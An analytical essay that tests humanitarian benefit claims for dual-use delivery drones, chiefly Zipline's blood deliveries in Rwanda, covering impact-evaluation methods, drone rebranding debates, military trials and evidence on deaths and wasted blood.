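# Testing the claimed humanitarian benefits of dual-use autonomous technology

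## What a humanitarian benefit claim is, and how it justifies dual-use technology

A humanitarian benefit claim is a statement that a technology has done, or will do, a specific amount of good for specific people, and it is offered as a reason to allow, fund or release the technology. Companies and governments have made such claims for delivery drones, health advice by text message, cheap laptops for schools and AI systems that answer medical questions. The claims matter most when the technology can also do harm, because the promised good has to make up for that risk.

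One example of a humanitarian benefit claim comes from Zipline, an American company that flies blood, vaccines and medicines in small drones to hospitals and clinics in Rwanda, Ghana and several other countries. On its website, Zipline (2022) headlined the summary of a research paper on Rwandan hospitals with the claim that drone delivery "reduces in-hospital maternal mortality by up to 51%".

Judging that requires knowing which deaths the number counts, and the accounts differ. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Rwanda is using drones to improve health care*, an article from the business school where some of the researchers work, it counts mothers with postpartum haemorrhage (heavy bleeding after birth) who died in hospitals on the drone network. In Zipline's *Preventing maternal deaths through faster blood delivery*, the 51% is a fall in "nationwide" hospital deaths from that bleeding.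 Caitlin Burton, who runs Zipline's African business, went further in a briefing published in the US State Department's *How American drones deliver vital medical supplies in five African countries* (2025). She said that maternal deaths were "down by more than half" at the facilities Zipline serves, and that the company and its partners had cut them by 56 percent. Burton's figure may rest on other data. But by Zipline's own account, haemorrhage causes nearly a quarter of documented maternal deaths in Rwanda, so halving deaths from haemorrhage would cut total maternal deaths by about an eighth.

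A percentage doesn't show how many women it represents or whether deaths were already falling, and something more ordinary might have saved the same women. The 2022 summary compared drones with paving the roads and concluded that the benefits should be weighed against the costs. These details matter because the claims help to win money and permission. In November 2025, Zipline announced an award of up to $150 million from the State Department and, in the same release, credited its service with helping doctors save tens of thousands of lives (Zipline, 2025). Devex, a development news outlet, describes the award in *State Dept grants $150M to Zipline to triple African drone operations* as one of the first big American commitments to global health since the Trump administration froze foreign aid.

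### How a delivery-drone network works

The network runs from a hub, a warehouse with a launcher, which in Rwanda the national blood bank restocks two or three times a week. A hospital phones or texts its order, and within ten minutes hub staff have packed it into the belly of a drone and launched it, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The drone has fixed wings and can't take off vertically, so a catapult launches it. It then follows a preplanned route. For Zipline's flights in Arkansas, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Reevaluation of the Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) gives a usual height of 250 to 400 feet. Near the hospital the drone descends to 30 or 40 feet, opens its bay doors and drops a box on a parachute, according to the trade magazine Unmanned Systems Technology. Hospital staff get a text message, fetch the box and test the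 blood before giving it to anyone. The drone flies back to the hub, where a wire catches it and the crew prepare it for the next flight. In the typical order described in *Measuring Zipline's Impact on Health Access, Availability, and Supply Chain in Ghana* (2022), by the evaluation firm IDinsight, the customer orders at 8:00, and the drone takes off at 8:10, delivers at 8:25 and is back by 8:40.

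### Two meanings of "dual-use"

Popular Science's *Speedy drones are helping Ghana test for the novel coronavirus* compares the doors on the belly of Zipline's delivery drone to a bomb bay. The comparison is fair up to a point, because a drone that can drop a few pounds of blood on a chosen spot behind a range of hills could drop explosives there instead.

The term "dual-use" has two meanings. In arms control and export law, a dual-use technology has both civilian and military purposes. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the EU's summary of its own rules, gives this definition. Under those rules, exporters need a permit for a long list of items that includes nuclear materials, lasers, navigation equipment and software. In the wider, moral sense, a dual-use technology has a good or at least harmless purpose and also a harmful use that its makers did not intend. *Is open robotics innovation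 a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which in the 1990s applied it to technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. The paper adopts the wider meaning for its own work on robots. Both meanings were in use by 2004, when the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* gave the arms-control definition and also raised concerns about techniques that serve both "human betterment" and bioterrorism.

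The two meanings often apply to the same technology. Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian manufacturers now use Betaflight, an open-source program for flying small drones, to steer their kamikaze drones. They add that military use is not necessarily misuse, and the two meanings sometimes differ. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens, 2026) mentions a quantum brain scanner that checks soldiers for blast damage, a military use that few people would want to forbid. Conversely, EU rules require a permit to export surveillance technology that a buyer is likely to use for internal repression, which a police force can carry out without an army. The wider meaning covers all of these cases, so it is the one a humanitarian argument has to address.

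A technology's first purpose does not determine its later ones. *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a 2026 paper on robot swarms that work alongside human rescuers, gives the example of a flood-mapping system that may later support border surveillance. A category that rescuers created to find people in need may later be treated as a sign of threat. Technologies also move from coercive uses to humanitarian ones.

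Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens argue that "dual-use" describes only what a technology could do, and that a moral judgement must also consider its users, purpose and circumstances. That seems right, so the burden of justification falls on whoever wants to go ahead with the technology.

### What counts as autonomous

Zipline calls its deliveries autonomous and had counted 1.8 million of them by November 2025. European regulators use the word more strictly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) defines an operation as autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene. *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, describes an autonomous drone as one that uses artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies, whereas an automatic drone flies a predetermined route and needs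 its pilot to take over when something unexpected happens. In Britain, the CAA's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* adds that a drone that flies home by itself after losing its control link does not become autonomous by doing so, because it is following a pre-programmed procedure. By these standards, a drone is automatic if it flies a preplanned route and a pilot at a screen can step in.

In benefit claims, the term has a looser meaning, covering any machine or software that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. *Demonstration of autonomous fixed‐wing drone delivery of prescribed medications in remote islands* describes a project in which Zipline's drones carried medicines to remote Japanese islands. The person receiving the medicines checked that the drop site was safe and gave permission, and the drone then used the wind to compute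 when to release them. For software, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers mean it to operate without the user, and sets out five levels that differ in the role the user keeps. The looser meaning suits this subject because much of the good and much of the danger come from needing fewer people. If no one has to steer each flight, a small crew can supply many hospitals, but a small armed group can also send out many aircraft.

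### The argument in four premises

Someone who defends a dual-use technology by the good it does is relying on four premises, whether or not they state them all:

1. Effect: the technology causes the good.
2. Reach: the good arrives at scale, for the people named, at a cost that someone can bear.
3. Dependence: people would lose the good without this release.
4. Weight: the good outweighs the added risk.

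The conclusion of the argument is that the release should go ahead. "Release" means making a system available to others, whether by giving a few chosen users access or by publishing everything needed to copy it. Copying an AI model requires its weights, the numbers that make it work.

In an invented example, a company has designed a cheap delivery drone and wants to publish the plans and flight software so that any health ministry can build it. The company says the drones will save 200 mothers a year in one mountainous country. Critics reply that armed groups will also build the drone and use it to drop explosives. Everyone's best guess is that this would kill 20 people a year who would otherwise live. If the four premises are true, the company has a decent case for publishing.

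Now suppose the drones saved nobody. Deaths fell in the districts that tried them, but they fell just as fast in neighboring districts, because the government hired midwives everywhere that year. The company would then be asking the country to accept 20 deaths for no benefit.

Or suppose the drones work but the assumption about reach is false. The estimate of 200 lives was based on 50 hospitals being able to give transfusions, with four lives saved at each, but only five hospitals in the country can. The drones save 20 women, the explosives kill 20 other people, and the ministry still has to pay for the hubs.

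Dependence can fail even if everything the company says about its drones is correct. The company could keep the plans private, fly the drones for the ministry as a paid service, and still save 190 of the 200 lives. Publishing the plans would then save ten more people but lead to 20 deaths. Because the decision is whether to publish, only those ten lives count as a benefit of publishing.

Finally, leave all of that intact and suppose the guess about the armed groups was too low. None of them could build such an aircraft before, the plans make it easy, and 300 people die each year. Weight is false, and it sinks the argument unaided. (Strictly speaking, weight tends to go down with any of the others, since a smaller good outweighs less. It needs a line of its own because it can also fail when they hold.)

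Real claims are more likely to be partly wrong, and partial errors multiply, even when none looks outrageous by itself. If the drones serve half the promised hospitals and save half the promised number of women at each, and the paid service would have saved half of those women anyway, the benefit falls from 200 lives saved to 25.

The four premises call for different evidence. In Zipline's 2025 announcement, "tens of thousands of lives" saved is a claim of effect. The claim of reach is a forecast that the service could grow to 15,000 health facilities and up to 130 million people, a figure that counts everyone those facilities serve, including the many who will never need anything from a drone. A comparison with ordinary supply, which in some places takes 13 days on average from order to delivery, suggests dependence, but a better truck service might close much of the gap. Weight, the premise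 that the benefits outweigh the risks, hardly matters to a government buying deliveries, but it would matter immediately if the company proposed to give away the flight software.

It is easy to overlook whether a benefit depends on a technology, because proof that the technology works can feel like proof that people need it. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, an article on science in Latin America, treats this question as part of the dilemma and says scientists should ask whether another approach could bring similar benefits at less risk. Harm should be judged in the same way. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what people could already do without it, and this should be weighed against its marginal benefit, the good it adds to what people could already do. Comparing the total good of drones with the marginal harm of one publication makes the publication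 look better than it is, while comparing total harm with marginal good makes it look worse.

Even with the right quantities, the weighing is partly subjective. Righetti and Boulanin make this point and add that the people who benefit from a technology are likely to see the matter differently from the people its misuse may hurt. In the invented case, the mothers and the bombing victims are different people and may live in different countries.

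### How evaluators measure an effect

Effect, reach and cost are matters of fact, and evaluators have standard tools for measuring them. The examples all use another invented country, which has 40 hospitals. Drones deliver to 20 of them, which together handle 40,000 births a year, and the 20 without deliveries handle the same number.

An output is what a programme delivers, and an outcome is what changes in people's lives. For a drone delivery programme, dropping 10,000 boxes in a year is an output, and 20 fewer mothers dying is an outcome. Zipline says it delivered 28,754 units of blood in Rwanda in 2023, on average within 42 minutes of the order, and both figures are outputs. For a delivery to save a life, staff have to fetch the box, the blood has to pass its tests, somebody has to give the transfusion in time, and the patient has to be someone who would otherwise have died.

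That last condition is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the technology. Suppose 100 mothers died in the hospitals served by drones in the year before the drones came, and 60 in the year after. If better-trained midwives would have brought the deaths down to 80 anyway, the drones saved 20 lives, not 40. Nobody can observe the year without drones, so evaluators have to estimate how many mothers would have died, and their methods use different comparisons to do this.

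In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who gets the technology. If 20 of the 40 hospitals are drawn by lot to receive drones, and 60 patients die there against 80 in the others, the estimated benefit is 20 lives saved. The lottery makes the two groups alike, apart from chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Such a trial is hard to run for drones because one hub can serve every hospital within range. A clean trial would therefore have to draw lots among whole regions, and governments have other reasons for putting hubs where they do.

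Difference-in-differences does not require a lottery. The evaluator compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose deaths in the drone hospitals fell from 100 to 60 while deaths elsewhere fell from 90 to 70. Deaths fell by 40 in the first group and 20 in the second, so the estimate is that drones saved 20 lives. This assumes that, without drones, the two groups would have changed in parallel, meaning by the same number of deaths. The assumption fails if the ministry gave drones first to hospitals that were already improving faster. If deaths would instead have fallen by the same percentage in both groups, the drone hospitals would have had about 78 deaths without drones, and the estimate drops to 18.

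The researchers in Rwanda used a version of this method that relies on a staggered rollout, in which hospitals joined the network on different dates. In Ghana, IDinsight used a matching design, comparing facilities inside the drone zones with facilities outside them that were similar at the start. Matching can only balance recorded characteristics.

If every hospital gets drones in the same month, there's no comparison group. The evaluator can instead use an interrupted time series, extending the earlier trend and looking for a break from it. If 30, 28, 26 and 24 mothers die in four successive quarters, the trend predicts 22 deaths in the next. If the drones start and 17 die, the estimate is five lives saved in that quarter. A real analysis needs far more than four points. The estimate can be wrong if something else that affects deaths, such as a new ambulance service, began at the same time.

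An estimate also needs a confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance could have moved the result. Evaluators usually give a 95% interval, from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. In the trial with 60 deaths against 80, if the deaths are independent of one another, the interval around the estimate of 20 lives saved runs from about minus 3 to 43, where minus 3 means that the drones did slight harm. Even with a fair lottery and a quarter fewer deaths, the trial would not rule out that the drones had no effect. Ten times as many hospitals with the same death rates would give an estimate of 200 lives and an interval from about 127 to 273. This problem recurs in claims about deaths in childbirth, because such deaths occur in a small share of births even where the rate is far too high.

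The drop from 80 deaths to 60 is a relative effect of 25%. The absolute effect is 20 deaths, or 50 fewer per 100,000 births. In a country where eight mothers die per 100,000 births, the same 25% drop would mean two fewer deaths per 100,000. A similar confusion arises with figures that are already percentages. If the share of vaccinated children rises from 40% to 50%, it has gone up by ten percentage points and also by 25%, and a press officer can report either figure.

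The last step is to estimate cost-effectiveness, and any errors in the earlier steps carry over into it. If the network costs $2 million a year and saves 20 mothers, the cost per death averted is $100,000. If the evaluator had credited it with all 40, the cost would have appeared to be $50,000. To compare programmes that prevent different kinds of suffering, health economists often count disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the years of healthy life lost to early death or illness. If each mother saved gains 50 healthy years, the network averts 1,000 DALYs at $2,000 each. If it also replaces road deliveries that used to cost $500,000, the extra cost is $1.5 million, or $1,500 per DALY averted, which economists call the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio.

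Any such ratio may rest on a health gain that nobody observed, and it may leave out some of the costs. *Current and potential uses of drones in healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa*, a review of the research, covers both empirical studies and modelled ones, in which researchers calculated the deaths averted from assumptions and partial data. A ratio worked out for a health ministry can also leave out what a donor paid. Zipline's planned expansion has both kinds of payer, with the United States funding new hubs and the African governments paying up to $400 million in fees.

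## The "good drone": how humanitarian uses came to justify a military technology

A claim of humanitarian benefit can change what people do long before anyone has measured the benefit. A regulator may grant a blood delivery service an exemption that it would refuse a takeaway chain, and investors and donors may provide money. The claim can also improve the reputation of a whole industry, including companies that have never delivered blood. These effects don't depend on the claim being true, so anyone who looks only at deaths and costs will miss them.

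Drones are a good case to study because their reputation started so low. In The Cipher Brief, a security news site, Kristin Bergtora Sandvik of the Peace Research Institute Oslo described them as "a dual-use technology with a uniquely bad reputation", blamed around the world for remote warfare that had killed thousands of civilians. She wrote that the industry had a considerable interest in improving their image with regulators, customers and the public, and that stories of drones relieving humanitarian crises were central to the effort.

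### The "war dividend"

Sandvik and Lohne (2014), in *The Rise of the Humanitarian Drone*, called the humanitarian drone a "war dividend", a gain for aid work from aircraft that came out of war. They examined surveillance, cargo and armed drones, including both transfers to humanitarian use that had already happened and ones they expected. They worried in part that military habits would come with the aircraft. Armies think in terms of targets, surgical precision and acting from a distance, and an aid agency that studies refugees through an overhead camera may start to think that way too.

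There was also a commercial side. Patrick Meier, who promoted small drones for relief work, summarised the article in a blog post of the same name, iRevolutions' *The Rise of the Humanitarian Drone* (2014). By his account, Sandvik and Lohne thought the idea of a humanitarian drone was useful to military vendors, who needed new markets because the US defence budget was shrinking. They warned that aid organisations could end up helping the industry to build its moral case. Meier agreed only in part. The study left out small drones, he wrote, and relief groups were already using those cheaply and ethically. (Both sides knew each other. Sandvik sat on the advisory board of the Humanitarian UAV Network, whose mission Meier was defending.)

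Sandvik, Jumbert and Lohne argued in *Drones for Good?* that the main purpose of lobbying for humanitarian uses was to rebrand drones, and they quoted an industry line that "drones don't just end human life, they also save it". They also described the field as driven by supply, with manufacturers offering solutions in need of a problem. A 2016 survey of people in the aid world by the Swiss Foundation for Mine Action, which Sandvik reported in The Cipher Brief, fits this description. It found that 60% viewed drones positively and 22% negatively, but only about one in ten had any experience of drones in humanitarian settings. Even if everyone with that experience viewed drones positively, about five-sixths of the approval came from people without it.

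The same article gives two good examples of how a reputation drones earn in one task gets extended to another. In 2014 a surveillance drone belonging to the UN peacekeeping force in the Democratic Republic of Congo spotted a boat capsizing on Lake Kivu, and peacekeepers went to help. UN officials repeatedly cited the incident as evidence of the humanitarian advantages of drones. But the force had a mandate to "neutralize" armed groups, and it had acquired the drone after critics faulted it for failing to stop a rebel advance. In wildlife protection, researchers have flown drones to find chimpanzees, while rangers in South Africa's Kruger National Park acted on information from a drone and killed a poacher in the firefight that followed. Both uses count as conservation. Sandvik and colleagues object that watching animals and targeting poachers are morally different activities. They are surely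 right, so the good done by finding chimpanzees doesn't justify using drones against poachers.

In *Les drones humanitaires*, Sandvik and Jumbert (2015) asked both what drones can do for humanitarianism and what humanitarianism is doing for drones. According to their edited book, *The Good Drone* (2016), people who talk about drone warfare took over the story of the life-saving drone and used it to present war as "more human".

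### Precision as a humanitarian claim

Supporters of armed drones argue that they are humane weapons because a drone crew sees the battlefield better than a fighter pilot, so it can tell combatants from bystanders more reliably and kill fewer civilians. They also argue that drones let a government reach its goals sooner without risking its own soldiers, and make full-scale war less likely by killing selected individuals. Sandvik and colleagues quote one commentator who called combat drones the "most discriminatingly humanitarian technology" available.

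Like any claim of benefit, this one depends on a counterfactual. In an invented case, a government bombs from fighter planes 100 times a year and kills three bystanders each time, or 300 a year. It switches to drones, which kill one bystander per strike. If it still carries out 100 strikes a year, the switch saves 200 lives. But drones are cheaper and risk no pilot, so the government may order strikes it would not have ordered with planes. At 300 strikes, the drones kill as many bystanders as the planes did, and at 400 they kill 100 more, despite being more precise.

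So the argument depends on how many extra strikes there are. Sandvik and colleagues report that, according to some observers, armed drones have become a reason for military action in themselves, because the number of people a drone can target sets the scope of a campaign. They don't estimate how many strikes this adds. They also argue that talk of humane drones may make force itself seem more legitimate, which is even harder to measure. I would not treat either claim as proved, but defenders don't answer them by comparing one drone strike with one bombing raid.

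A case in GISF's *How drones are reshaping humanitarian space* (2026), a paper from a security forum for aid organisations, shows how hard it is to check a claim of precision. Haiti's government hired a private company, Vectus Global, to help it fight gangs. In 141 armed drone strikes between March 2025 and January 2026, the company killed more than 1,200 people, of whom at least 60 were civilians, 17 of them children. The civilian share could be higher than the one in twenty these figures imply, because 60 is a minimum. There are also no public rules of engagement, so outsiders can't tell whom the operators were allowed to kill. The UN's human rights chief called several of the strikes unlawful. Drones look best when compared with bombing from fighter planes, but it isn't obvious that this was the alternative in Haiti.

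### Rwanda as a legal opening

Zipline doesn't fit the idea of a war dividend very well, because it had no military product to rebrand. It was a start-up that had its own aircraft design and a plan for civilian deliveries but lacked permission to fly.

Zipline's chief executive, Keller Rinaudo Cliffton, describes the company's early fundraising in *Inside Zipline's Autonomous System*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. Potential investors asked him whether the service would be illegal in the United States. When he said yes, most replied that they didn't invest in illegal things. The company therefore looked for a country where the service would be very valuable, and in 2016 it began delivering blood in Rwanda. He says this gave it "a use case that was so powerful" that a government would work closely with the company to make the flights legal, or at least to exempt them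 from its rules. Alfred Lin, a Zipline board member who was interviewing him, described the American ban more narrowly as a ban on flying beyond the operator's sight, which has much the same effect on a delivery company.

In the early days, he similarly told Digital Trends that the American aviation regulator was more averse to risk than most, and that drone delivery would start in places where the need was very high. Trevor Mogg wrote for the same site that Zipline hoped its record in Rwanda would convince the American authorities. The company eventually got its approval, helped by the coronavirus pandemic. According to DroneXL (2020), a drone news site, the regulator first let Zipline deliver medical supplies and protective equipment in the US during the pandemic, and the company flew in engineers from Rwanda to train their American counterparts. Sequoia Capital's *Zipline ft Keller Cliffton*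 lists it among the first companies with approval to fly autonomous drones beyond the operator's sight in the US. By the time Masters of Scale interviewed Cliffton for *The world's largest drone delivery service comes for retail*, the company had expanded from delivering blood to delivering shopping.

The flights for Rwandan patients therefore helped open the way for a service that delivers lunch to Americans. This isn't a scandal, since Rwandan patients didn't lose any blood supplies as a result, but the humanitarian claim also had commercial value for the company. *Supporting value sensitivity in the humanitarian use of drones* (Wang, Christen and colleagues, 2022) identifies a general risk that, because drone technology changes faster than aviation authorities are used to moving, powerful companies may exploit the pressure on regulators to shape the rules to their own advantage. The same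 researchers found that writers on the ethics of humanitarian drones had paid less attention to the tension between profit and humanitarian goals than to harm and privacy.

The harsher reading is that Africa served as a test site. In The Cipher Brief, Sandvik wrote that companies selling cargo drones freely admit that "doing good" and testing their products go together, because flying immature technology over crowded Western cities would be neither possible nor legal. Zipline's start in Rwanda was certainly a test. Cliffton says the company had a contract to serve 21 hospitals but served only one for the first nine months, with staff working through the night because nothing worked. The aircraft was about 15% of the problem, and the rest was stock control, ordering, maintenance, and fitting in with a national health system and an aviation authority.

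Rwanda's government took an active part in this, though. A few years earlier it had opposed the UN's surveillance drones in neighbouring Congo, saying it did not want Africa to become a "laboratory for foreign intelligence devices". It also had its own interests there, since others had accused it of helping the rebels. It then chose to admit Zipline and wrote rules for the purpose. In Small Wars Journal, the company's chief executive described Rwanda as one of the first countries with comprehensive regulations for commercial drones. The World Economic Forum (2017) noted a popular story in which African countries try ideas that Western ones are too slow or too strictly regulated to try. A government that decides the benefits outweigh the early problems may well be right, provided it can see the evidence and end the contract.

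### Blood deliveries for the military

Zipline's drone delivery moved from a civilian health service to the military, the reverse of a war dividend. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, gave the company a $2.5 million contract. According to Graham Warwick's *Zipline To Demo Drone Delivery For Pentagon*, the purpose was to show what medical drone delivery could do in humanitarian crises and disaster zones.

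The work was more military than that suggests. Zipline and the Pentagon began exploring drone delivery for forward-deployed troops in 2018, and that October the Defense Department asked the company to show how quickly it could set up at a base in the western United States. Eight drones flew 227 sorties, some in darkness, rain and thick fog. From 30 July to 5 September 2019, Zipline took part in four exercises in Australia with the US Marine Corps and the Australian Defence Force. The company reported more than 400 deliveries in a release reprinted by DroneLife (McNabb 2019, *Zipline is Using Drones to Redefine Humanitarian Care in Combat*). They included mock blood for the Marines' forward trauma teams, supplies for simulated mass-casualty events, and 150 pounds of cargo delivered in under three hours. Live artillery was fired during the exercises. Defense One's *US Marines Try Using Drones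 to Bring Blood to Battle* (2019) gives a slightly lower count of 381 drops from 461 sorties.

A company spokesperson told Andrew White, in *Australian and US forces trial UAV-dropped medical supply service*, that the Pentagon had wanted to learn, among other things, whether Zipline could deploy quickly, work with ground forces, keep clear of military aircraft and "swarm aid" to the scene of mass casualties. In the release, Cliffton called the US military one of the largest providers of life-saving care in conflicts and disasters, and looked ahead to the technology's possible use on the front lines. Becker's Hospital Review's *Defense Department testing drones for medical supply delivery* reported that the company planned five times as many flights with the Pentagon unit the following year.

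This partly supports Sandvik and Jumbert's argument. The release put combat, humanitarian and disaster care into a single phrase and listed the company's deliveries in Rwanda and Ghana alongside the exercises, so the civilian record helped to sell the military service. But Zipline offered the Marines blood for the wounded, which is a humane use even though it counts as military in the export-control sense, and it made no claim about precise killing. A Marine officer, Lieutenant Shane Kim, told Defense One that the service filled a gap in the rapid resupply of life-saving medical goods. A possible objection is that a quick, hard-to-stop supply line helps an army to fight, and that the 4.5-pound box could carry things other than blood.

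Since then Zipline's political appeal has widened again, as opinion writers and officials have found uses for the company that have little to do with medicine. *Zipline Medical Drones Show How U.S. Aid should Work*, published in The National Interest, argued that each delivery could win hearts and minds for the United States in a way that a new Chinese stadium could not. On the podcast, Cliffton said that the State Department's funding would save lives and help the US secure its lead in manufacturing and robotics. DroneXL (2026) interpreted the US commerce secretary's visit to Zipline's factory as a sign of the company's place in the debate on American "drone dominance".

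### When a humanitarian drone is acceptable

In *Drones in humanitarian contexts, robot ethics, and the human–robot interaction*, van Wynsberghe and Comes (2019) raise ethical concerns about humanitarian drones but say explicitly that these concerns don't make the drones unethical. They ask how drones affect the relationship between people who give help and people who receive it, and they work through a hypothetical case in which a drone inspects a migrant detention centre in place of a Red Cross visitor.

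The drone could count rooms and see fights. It would miss illness and trauma, and inspectors who stopped visiting would gradually lose the skill of noticing them. Detainees would also lose the human contact that comes with a visit. Van Wynsberghe and Comes cite a detainee who recovered some feeling of dignity from a few drops of perfume, a gift from an aid worker. People below would not know who was flying the drone or why, which is frightening for anyone who has fled persecution. The drone might also harm them in ways they don't show. Black bears fitted with heart monitors were under stress when drones flew over, even when they didn't run away. Van Wynsberghe and Comes think that whether humanitarian drones are acceptable depends on studies of such effects in people. They would accept a drone that surveys the grounds while a human visitor talks to the detainees inside.

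These objections apply less to blood delivery. A parachuted box replaces a delivery by van or motorbike, and a nurse still gives the transfusion in person. People who live under the route still have reason to worry about not knowing who is flying the drone, but a government could ease much of that worry by telling them.

Others reply to the critics that tools are neutral and only their users are good or bad. GISF comes close to this view in calling drones tools that intensify existing threats, although it also warns that they reflect the interests of whoever controls them. Sandvik and colleagues reject neutrality, arguing that a technology makes some political and military projects easier than others. Both views are partly right. A particular drone is as good or bad as its mission, but designers and sellers decide which missions are easy. Zipline's aircraft needs a catapult, a wire to catch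 it and a staffed hub. A hobby drone can fit in a backpack, and van Wynsberghe and Comes say the cheapest cost $200 or less. An armed group would find the hobby drone far more useful, regardless of anyone's intentions.

### Why a selfish motive doesn't make a claim false

Critics of the "good drone" have shown that companies gain from humanitarian claims, but this doesn't mean the claims are wrong. Whether they are true depends on what happened in the hospitals.

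A speaker's motive affects how much a statement is worth as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a delivery service saves lives, and the company then announces that it does. If the company would have said so whether or not it was true, the reader should stay at 30%. Dropping to 10% because the company makes money would be a mistake. Now suppose an evaluator with nothing to gain reports that the service saves lives, and that such evaluators report success for 80% of services that work and 20% of those that don't. The reader should then move up to about 63%.

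Self-interest can even push a company towards a real need. Zipline wanted an exemption, and a government was more likely to grant one for a service its hospitals lacked. In another version of the company's origins, which Cliffton told Fortune (2019), a student had built a system that let health workers text emergency requests for medicines and vaccines. Thousands of requests came in that the government had no way to meet, and Cliffton called the list "a database of death". The two stories are compatible, although this one starts with patients and the other with American law. Eric Watson, who leads systems engineering and safety at Zipline, says that when he asked doctors and laboratory staff in Rwanda about the service, their main complaint was that it was open only 12 hours a day. This account also comes from the company, but the complaint is one that people who needed the service would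 make. Whether the deliveries reduced deaths has to be judged from the hospital studies.

### Civilian drones in recent wars

There is plentiful evidence of harm from comparable civilian drones. According to GISF, Islamic State was one of the first non-state armed groups to use commercial drones as weapons on a large scale, from around 2014 to 2017, and other militants learned from it. Mexican cartels have since armed commercial drones against rivals and security forces. The Stimson Center reported estimates of nearly 6,000 non-military drones in Ukraine, far more than the country's advanced military drones. Soldiers, paramilitaries and civilians used the non-military drones largely to watch the enemy. *No Monopoly Left* (Goxho, 2026) cites UN human rights monitors' finding that short-range drones had become the most dangerous weapon for civilians in Ukraine.

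Insecurity Insight, a group that tracks attacks on aid and health care, counted at least 426 cases between 2016 and 2024 in which explosive drones affected relief work or medical services. The drones killed at least 21 aid workers and 73 health workers. The number of countries with such incidents rose from five in 2022 to twelve in 2024. GISF, which reports these figures, warns that many incidents go unrecorded. The totals also don't separate adapted civilian drones from military ones.

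GISF's account of attackers covers armies, armed groups, criminal gangs and private contractors, but no medical delivery networks. That is only weak evidence that no such network has ever carried out an attack, because GISF was writing about threats to aid work, not auditing delivery companies. It does suggest that the main danger so far has come from drones anyone can buy rather than from services an operator runs from its own hubs. But an operator can lose control of its aircraft. When Zipline was working with the Marines, operations researcher Brent Thomas named hacking as a primary concern.

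Unarmed medical drones can also do harm. GISF points out that a drone overhead looks the same whether it is delivering aid, making a map or spying. People who have learned to fear drones may stop trusting an aid organisation that flies one, and the organisation may respond by becoming more guarded, which makes it look even more suspicious. This had already happened around Goma in eastern Congo, where aid groups complained that local people had not heard why the UN's drones were there and assumed the purpose was military. In 2014 the UN's humanitarian office recommended using drones in natural disasters and keeping them out of conflict zones.

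## Blood delivery by drone in Rwanda: speed, waste and deaths

Rwanda is the best place to test whether delivery drones save lives. Its hospitals keep monthly records of admissions and deaths, and they joined Zipline's network on different dates from 2016, which gives researchers a comparison group.

Michigan Public's *They're a world leader in using drones for healthcare* (2026) tells the story of Noella Mukanoheli, who arrived at Kabgayi Hospital in southern Rwanda in April 2026, nine months pregnant and bleeding heavily. She needed five litres of blood, nearly all that a body holds, and the hospital had none of her type. Two drones dropped it in the courtyard within minutes, and she and her baby survived. She says her doctor told her she would have died without the drone, which is probably true. Before the drones, according to the hospital's deputy director, doctors there clamped blood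 vessels by hand while they waited, sometimes for hours, for blood from Kigali.

Counting rescues like Mukanoheli's overstates the benefit of drones, because hospitals could once have handled some of these emergencies with blood they had in stock. Kabgayi may have lacked her blood type partly because hospitals on the drone network now keep much less blood on the shelf. It is also only four miles from a drone hub, so few hospitals can expect blood as quickly. Mukanoheli had already spent three hours getting to a doctor, first by motorbike to a clinic without one and then in an ambulance that took two hours to cover about ten miles. A better test is whether fewer patients die in hospitals that have the service.

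### Faster deliveries and less wasted blood

Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022), in *The Lancet Global Health*, studied 20 health facilities between 2015 and 2019. They used the drone operator's records of 12,733 orders, 43% of which were emergencies. The average drone delivery took 49.6 minutes, which they calculated was 79 minutes faster than by road. The driving times were estimates from the regional blood centre, not measurements, and with estimates from Google Maps the difference was 98 minutes. UBC News' *Drones get blood to patients faster* (2022), a notice from the university where some of the researchers worked, reported that blood arrived 79 minutes faster than by ambulance, without mentioning that the driving times were estimates.

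The true saving could be larger or smaller. Hospital staff used to drive to the blood bank and back, so if the estimates cover only one direction, the real wait was longer. In allAfrica's *How Rwanda Turned Drones Into a Development Tool*, Swaibu Gatare of the National Centre for Blood Transfusion says each delivery saves 3.1 hours of health workers' time. (The same article gives the average delivery time in 2023 as 25 minutes, while Zipline's page gives 42.) The saving would be smaller where a hospital already had the right blood in its fridge, because the comparison assumes that someone would have had to drive.

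Even with these doubts, the gain in speed is large enough to matter medically. According to *Using unmanned aerial vehicles (drones) to improve access to blood* (Datta, Mondal and colleagues, 2026), the World Health Organization treats a need for blood as an emergency if the patient must have it within 60 minutes. The average drone delivery meets that limit, while the estimated drives take a little over two hours. But the time saved ranged from three minutes to 211, and a three-minute gain is unlikely to prevent a death.

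The evidence on waste is also good, although the amounts are small. Blood expires, and a hospital that keeps plenty of every type for emergencies will throw some of it away. Nisingizwe and colleagues used an interrupted time series and found that about seven fewer units expired each month after drone deliveries began (95% interval 2.4 to 11.8), which amounted to a 67% reduction after 12 months. They had no comparison group for this part, so the figure includes the effect of any other improvement in how hospitals managed their stock.

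A team from the Wharton business school and Rwanda, whose work on deaths is the main subject here, did have a comparison group. It found that waste of red blood cells fell by 40%, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The online appendix to the team's paper, *Last-mile Delivery in Health Care* by Jeon, Lucarelli and colleagues, gives the starting level as about one and a half wasted units per hospital per month. The drones cut that by roughly 0.6 units, or some 210 units a year across the 29 hospitals that joined. Rwanda as a whole lost 6% of its donated blood to overstocking in 2018, according to a health official cited in Reach Alliance's *From A to O-Positive* (2021). If that is right, even perfect stock control would have added only about 6% to the blood supply.

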